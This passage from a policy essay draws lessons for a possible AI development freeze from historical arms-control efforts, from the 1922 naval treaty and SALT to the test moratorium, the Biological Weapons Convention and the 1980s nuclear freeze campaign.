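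The five-year term ran out in October 1977, but both governments kept observing the limits. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with no more than 1,320 missiles carrying MIRVs. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both sides said they would comply anyway, but the United States abandoned that commitment in 1986, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

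### Will a follower sign before it draws level?

The Soviet Union refused the freeze offered in 1964, when it had about a quarter as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, and accepted one in 1972, when it had one and a half times as many. This may mean that a follower will not sign before it reaches parity, but the 1964 offer would also have put inspectors on Soviet soil, which the 1972 agreement did not. Tsarapkin's hint suggests that inspections were an obstacle in themselves, so it is hard to know how much of the refusal was about numbers.

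Japan was well behind when it signed. It was already spending about a third of its national budget on the navy, and the United States could easily have outbuilt it. Russia was also behind when it proposed the freeze in 1899.

Which way a government expected the gap to move is a better guide to whether it would accept a freeze than parity is. Russia and Japan expected to lose ground in a race, so even a freeze that left them behind was better than no freeze. Germany in 1899 and the Soviet Union in 1964 expected to gain ground, so they had no reason to stop. A rule like this is easy to fit after the event, especially with so few cases, but it explains all of them and the parity rule doesn't.

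It is unclear how the rule applies to China. China resembles the Soviet Union in 1964 if McGuire is right that it is close enough to believe it can catch up, but it is closer to Japan in 1922 if its shortage of chips means that a race would leave it further behind. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a country favours arms control because it is behind fits Russia in 1899 better than China today.

McNamara (2024) accepts the comparison between AI and an arms race in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that leaders often assume that a country that falls behind in AI will soon stop being a great power. A government that believes this would be very reluctant to sign an agreement that gave up its chance of catching up.

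Rival powers' relative strength is harder to see in AI than it was in naval competition. In 1921 anyone could count battleships and estimate what American shipyards could build. Estimates of the American lead in AI range from two months to well over a year, and each government can choose the one it prefers. Two well-informed governments could therefore both expect to gain from a race, while in 1921 it was much harder for Japan and the United States to both expect that.

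The treaty of 1922 also suggests that a country that is behind might accept a freeze in return for a concession on something else. Japan gave up battleships in return for a promise about naval bases, which threatened it more directly than a few extra ships would have. China might similarly value a promise that the United States would not tighten its chip controls. That promise would be less reliable, because Japan would have had years to notice a fortified base being built, while the chip rule of November 2026 took effect three days after the Commerce Department issued it.

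An AI agreement would also need a rule for unfinished data centres. The *Mutsu* was only one ship, and the 91 unfinished silos were about 6% of the Soviet total. But if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the chips on order at signing could outnumber those already installed. Whether to count them could then matter more than the agreed ratio.

### Where the competition moves

In 1922 and 1972 governments froze something that was easy to count, and competition moved to what the agreements did not limit. The proposals of 1899 and 1964 were broader. Russia wanted to ban more advanced weapons as well as larger armies, and Johnson wanted to freeze the characteristics of missiles as well as their number. Other governments refused both proposals. They had other reasons too, but a limit on quality is harder to enforce because somebody has to monitor research and testing, and in 1964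 American officials could not agree among themselves on how to do that.

The freezes did not cause all the competition that followed. The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in 1968, four years before SALT I. Britain already had cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons in 1922, which is partly why the negotiators chose that limit. But once a country had reached its ceiling on launchers, putting more warheads on each one was an obvious way to increase its striking power.

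Under a compute limit, algorithmic progress would let a developer get more capability from the same amount of compute, much as MIRVs let a country hit more targets from the same silo. The effect could be much larger with AI. A missile can lift only so much weight, so even the biggest carried around ten warheads, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on algorithmic efficiency.

The movement would also be harder to detect. The Soviet Union had to test its MIRVs in flight, and American sensors picked up the tests in 1973, two years before deployment, but an AI developer can test a better training method inside a building. Once the method works, rivals may copy it quickly. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 in four months, while the Soviet Union took five years to follow the United States with MIRVs.

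Negotiators eventually agreed to limit the new categories, after eight years for cruisers and seven for missiles with MIRVs. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, the same compute would be about 2,200 times as effective after seven years. A treaty on AI would need a way to change its limits within months, which neither the naval powers nor the SALT negotiators managed.

Some authors think the nuclear comparison is misleading. McNamara cites Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House as critics who believe it distracts from more realistic dangers, such as AI failures in national infrastructure. Dodge and Hochberg object that inspectors cannot count a general-purpose capability. SALT I is a partial answer, since its negotiators counted silos rather than capability. But the objection fits what went wrong with SALT I fairly well, because neither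 side could tell from a count of silos how many targets the other could hit.

McNamara defends the comparison but concedes that governments closely guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI and much of it will be fairly easy to copy. Ease of copying matters most for a freeze, because a new training method could spread to companies in countries that hadn't signed the agreement, whereas in 1972 two governments could close off a category of weapons by agreeing between themselves.

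### What a temporary freeze is worth

The Washington treaty stopped a battleship race for about 15 years, though it did not prevent war in the Pacific. The three main naval powers saved a great deal of money, and each year without the race had some value regardless of what happened later. In return, the United States accepted weaker bases in the Pacific. Japan captured Guam within days of Pearl Harbor and the Philippines within months. But Congress might not have paid to fortify them even without the treaty. For years it did not fund all the ships that the treaties allowed.

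SALT I achieved less. It stopped the growth in Soviet silos, but both sides' warheads multiplied. Its rule against interfering with each other's satellites was more durable, and later nuclear treaties repeated it. The two governments also agreed to raise suspected violations in private through a permanent commission, created by a companion treaty on missile defences. Both arrangements would have been useful even if the limits on launchers had lasted only a year or two. The AI incident channel might also outlast a failed freeze.

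McNamara suggests starting with something smaller than a treaty, by adapting Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, a Cold War idea in which one side makes a limited concession and invites the other to match it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with military spending shortly after Johnson took office, when the Soviet Union announced a cut in its military budget and Johnson announced one in return. The arrangement was easy to make and easy to abandon, and American spending was rising again within two years because of the Vietnam War. With AI, the first concession might be a short delay in one training run. The other side would have to take the delay on trust unless it had some way to check.

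A temporary AI freeze is worth more to someone who fears a race than to someone who fears losing control of AI. Pausing a race for a year is a gain in itself, as it was with battleships. But a year's pause in frontier training reduces the danger of losing control only if researchers learn something in that time, and once the freeze collapses they may have much less time to work out how to keep control.

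The capacity to build warships shrank during the naval building holiday. British factories that had made armour and heavy guns closed or found other work, and when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s it had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. A country that left the treaty therefore could not produce a fleet quickly. During an AI halt, the capacity to build more powerful systems would grow unless the agreement also limited chip production and research. A country that left could then advance quickly, and its rivals would have less time to respond.

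The terms of exit matter for the same reason. The Washington treaty required two years' notice and SALT I required six months'. A battleship took more than two years to build, so when Japan gave notice, its rivals could begin preparing before any new Japanese ship was ready. A follower in AI might need less than a year to overtake a leader that had stopped. Notice also tends to come after preparations have begun. Japanese naval staff asked for designs for the *Yamato* in October 1934, which the treaty did not forbid, two months before their government announced that it was leaving.

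## Earlier halts to weapons tests, research and production

A halt on frontier AI would limit what a country can develop, so Cold War attempts to stop countries testing, developing or producing weapons are closer precedents than freezes on the number of ships or missiles a country has. These attempts offer some evidence for both supporters and opponents of an AI freeze, though it is usually limited.

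### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout alarmed the public, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the others did too, while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban.

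The three countries did not sign a treaty. They all rushed through tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union continued into November. Eisenhower said the November tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the suspension for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). At the end of 1959 he let the American commitment expire. He said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was now free to test but would announce any resumption beforehand. Days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site.

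On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev announced that Soviet tests would resume, and they began the next day. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 tests over the next three months, while President John F. Kennedy spoke of more than 40 in two months.

Khrushchev went back on his pledge, but he announced the tests and broke no treaty. The Soviet Union had hidden its preparations, which nobody had promised not to make. His excuse, French testing, was thin. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow warned in May 1961 that further French tests would end Soviet restraint. An American delegate replied that France had not tested since that warning, according to a chronology published by ICAAD.

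The nuclear test moratorium lasted 34 months, but it doesn't show that rivals will stop on trust alone. Eisenhower's scientific advisers had told him that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon. A test ban would help preserve that lead. Trump, by contrast, sees the American lead in AI as a reason against a freeze.

### Who was ready to start again

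Khrushchev told his scientists in July 1961 that he would resume nuclear testing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only one who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He said new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. American intelligence later judged that the Soviet Union had been working on designs since 1958 and preparing the logistics since the spring of 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Soviet scientists therefore tested nearly three years' worth of designs in a few months. AI developers who spent a halt designing models they were not allowed to train could similarly train many of them soon after it ended.

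Weapons scientists had also learned to do more without tests. Sakharov's proposals for avoiding Soviet tests, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), included investing in computers and replacing tests with calculations. In the United States, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy in November 1961 that the newest American weapons went as far beyond tested designs as was prudent, and that further progress in most areas would require new tests. Seaborg was arguing for testing, but he was probably right that calculation had limits. A compute threshold would restrict AI researchers less than a test ban restricted weapons scientists, because AI researchers could still get new data from small experiments.

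The line between research and testing was unclear even then. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) describes a series of experiments, begun by scientists at Los Alamos in January 1960, that caused very small nuclear explosions. The nuclear yield in such experiments is typically less than the energy of the chemical explosives that set it off. The experiments exposed safety problems in existing weapons, which the United States then corrected. Eisenhower had said that laboratory work would continue, but a Soviet inspector might reasonably have called these experiments weapons tests.

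The United States was less ready than the Soviet Union to resume testing. It carried out small underground tests within two weeks, but its first atmospheric test came on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet tests began. Part of the delay was Kennedy's choice, since he announced preparations only on 2 November 1961, but the United States still needed almost six months from that date.

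A delay like that would keep the pause in Gan's model from holding. A leader in AI that needed 5.7 months to restart would have only 6.3 of its initial 12 months left to respond to a breakout. The model requires 6.89 months, so the two sides would race from the first day.

Kennedy rejected the idea of keeping the laboratories on standby during a halt to nuclear tests. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that the best scientists would not go on preparing for an experiment that might never happen. His administration had explored the idea and "found it impossible of execution". An AI company would find it easier to stay ready, because its engineers could keep working on permitted models with the same chips, but so would a rival planning to break the agreement.

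American officials also considered banning preparations. In November 1961, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether a test-ban treaty could prevent the kind of preparations the Soviet Union had made, and his colleagues could think of nothing to add to the treaty that would. The MIRI draft attempts to limit preparations by restricting research as well as training. Under an informal AI pause, however, both sides could prepare as much as they liked, and either could start a large training run the day after announcing the pause was over.

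The surprise did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Kennedy said the tests had not by themselves made it superior, though he feared another series might if the United States made no further progress. A country with a large nuclear arsenal could recover from one such surprise. Supporters of an AI halt who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence can't assume the leading country could do the same.

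### What the 1963 treaty left free

Negotiators spent years arguing about inspections because the instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans first wanted 20 inspections a year, later considered eight to ten enough, and might have accepted five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position", the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

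Bad data made the argument over detecting tests worse. In January 1959 the Americans said their latest underground tests showed that the Geneva scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the new figures. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years. An AI treaty could have the same problem if one government relied on a secret estimate of its rival's missing chips.

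In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the ban did not require inspectors. The treaty still allowed underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers continue developing nuclear weapons.

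Underground testing, the permitted method, also improved. In November 1961, Seaborg's committee doubted that tests much above 20 kilotons were feasible in a vertical hole. In March 1970, the United States exploded a device called Handley in a Nevada shaft. Its officially announced yield was more than a megaton, over 50 times the committee's figure. Developers under a compute threshold would have a similar incentive to get more from the small training runs they were still allowed.

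The 1963 treaty halted visible tests while the arms race continued, so it does not prove that rivals can halt a dangerous technology. Its clearest success was in public health. A study completed in 2001, which Burr and Montford cite, tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The treaty greatly reduced that danger because the visible tests themselves caused the harm. An AI treaty that banned only the training runs visible from outside would not have this advantage, because the danger comes from the finished model, however a developer trained it.

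China saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and refused to sign. Kennedy had hoped a ban would help stop China from getting the bomb, and told his negotiator to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and carried out another 22 atmospheric tests by 1980. Chinese officials who suspect that an AI freeze is meant to hold their country back can point to this precedent and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

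The treaty prompted the United States to prepare for a breakout. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that the country keep its laboratories working, improve its monitoring and stay able to resume the banned tests. Even so, readiness declined once testing stopped altogether. A 1993 presidential directive requires the United States to be able to test again within two to three years, and Steeves doubted in 2020 that it could. An AI leader would need to restart much faster and to practise doing so.

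### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the test ban by forbidding countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But it has no inspectors and does not ban research. A British draft had included a research ban and on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A research ban would have been hard to define, since scientists may need to grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine against it.

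President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. At the end of 1971, months before signing the treaty, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme. Much of it operated under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed 50,000 people at 52 sites, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

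In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not inspect the site. The first major defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach the West until October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, followed in 1992 (CISSM, 2013). Britain and the United States protested to Moscow after hearing Pasechnik's account, but Soviet officials decided to keep hiding the programme, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the Americans had been right about Sverdlovsk.

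Biopreparat is the best historical evidence that a rival might sign an AI treaty while planning to break it. It also suggests that an AI treaty should not rely heavily on whistleblowers. If Biopreparat employed an average of 25,000 people over 15 years and had one major defector in that time, it had one for every 375,000 years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 staff would have about a 0.05% chance of losing a defector in any year, compared with 87% if each person had a 1% chance of reporting it. The Soviet Union was a closed society, so this comparison is pessimistic, but informing on the government would also be difficult in China.

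Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he did not know his work broke the treaty, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). People can't report a violation if they don't know the rules. An AI treaty could require every laboratory to explain the rules to its staff, though a government would presumably ignore this requirement in a secret project.

However, the convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviet programme doesn't show that they would fail. Inspectors could count chips if an AI treaty covered them, but a ban on AI research alone would be almost as hard to check as the ban on biological weapons was in 1972. The convention also could not reassure a suspicious signatory. Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*,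 a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The Americans had stopped, but had no agreed way to prove it. If Washington obeyed an unverified ban on AI research, Beijing might still assume that it was cheating and use that to justify a secret project.

The ban did have effects elsewhere. More than 180 states have joined, and no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons. Members must forbid such weapons in their domestic law, and the United States made developing them a crime in 1990. Iraq and South Africa also broke the norm with secret programmes, but having to hide the work made it harder to train troops with the weapons or use them to threaten anyone.

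It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. Biological weapons are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States gave them up knowing it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence therefore can't treat the convention as proof that great powers will give up a technology they think could win a war. A secret AI programme could also be much more useful to a cheating government than Biopreparat was, because the government could use the system for research or cyberattacks without revealing that it existed.

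### The American freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a broader halt than either the test ban or the Biological Weapons Convention. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" (text as printed in Facing South, 1982). The freeze also covered missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. Unlike SALT I, it would have stopped most improvements to the weapons as well as limiting their number.

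Peace groups had already been calling for an American moratorium. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a bilateral one, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She was right about public opinion. According to an interview in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze in November 1980, and most towns in the area also voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That autumn, freeze referendums passed in nine of the ten states that held them. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

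Congress was more divided. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a resolution calling for an immediate freeze, to be followed by reductions. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered an alternative, with 61 sponsors in the Senate, that would let the United States first put new missiles in Europe to match Soviet ones. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," Jackson argued, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in August 1982 and passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then its supporters had accepted a condition that the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow in time, as Papers Past's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports. The Senate defeated a similar resolution.

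Reagan argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up and leave Moscow with no reason to negotiate cuts. The Soviet Union led in medium-range missiles in Europe and in large land-based missiles, but the United States had more strategic warheads overall. Forsberg's claim that the two sides were roughly equal was therefore at least as defensible as Reagan's claim that the United States was behind. Reagan's claim that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign was much less well supported. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the campaign.

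Trump has refused to slow down for the opposite reason, that the United States is ahead. A president can find a reason to refuse whether the country is ahead or behind, so campaigners for an AI halt may gain little by correcting his estimate of the lead. They would have to persuade him, or the voters, that the next systems are dangerous to their owners too.

### Did the campaign or the build-up bring the cuts?

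The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated the freeze, but they agreed in 1987 to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles, including those Jackson had wanted to deploy, and in 1991 to reduce their long-range forces. Wittner gives the campaign and its allies abroad much of the credit. He points out that in April 1982, a month after the Kennedy-Hatfield announcement, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met Western peace campaigners and said he had absorbed their ideas.

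Other historians think this gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost much of its force before Reagan's re-election in 1984 and had little influence on policy in his second term. According to a history excerpted by its publisher, Macmillan, the movement's cautious style limited its power, but it changed the public debate and made policymakers less confrontational. This middle position seems about right. The campaign probably affected what Reagan said and made negotiating more politically useful to him, but the large agreements came only after Gorbachev took power.

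Gorbachev's role also weakens the argument by some opponents of a freeze that Reagan's build-up forced the Soviet Union to accept cuts. When the new American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The missiles later gave Washington something to trade, but nobody knows what Washington could have got from a different Soviet leader, or what a freeze in 1982 would have led to.

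Building up first and negotiating reductions later would also work less well with AI. The two superpowers could destroy missiles and watch each other do it. Governments could destroy AI chips in the same way, but they could not make researchers forget a training method or prove that every copy of a model was gone. A country that built up AI to strengthen its bargaining position might therefore create something that no later agreement could remove.

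Wittner's conclusion that enough popular pressure can change government policy is harder to apply to two governments at once. American campaigners delivered more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations, but only the American government had to face those voters. A movement against AI could similarly push Washington into stopping without much influence on Beijing. Forsberg responded to this problem by demanding a mutual freeze, and Sanders has likewise asked Trump to negotiate one with Xi.

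The freeze campaign also had leverage that AI campaigners lack. In December 1982 Congress held up money for producing the MX, a new long-range missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited this to the movement. Congress could hold up the money because the government was paying for the missiles. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them, and the president could veto it.
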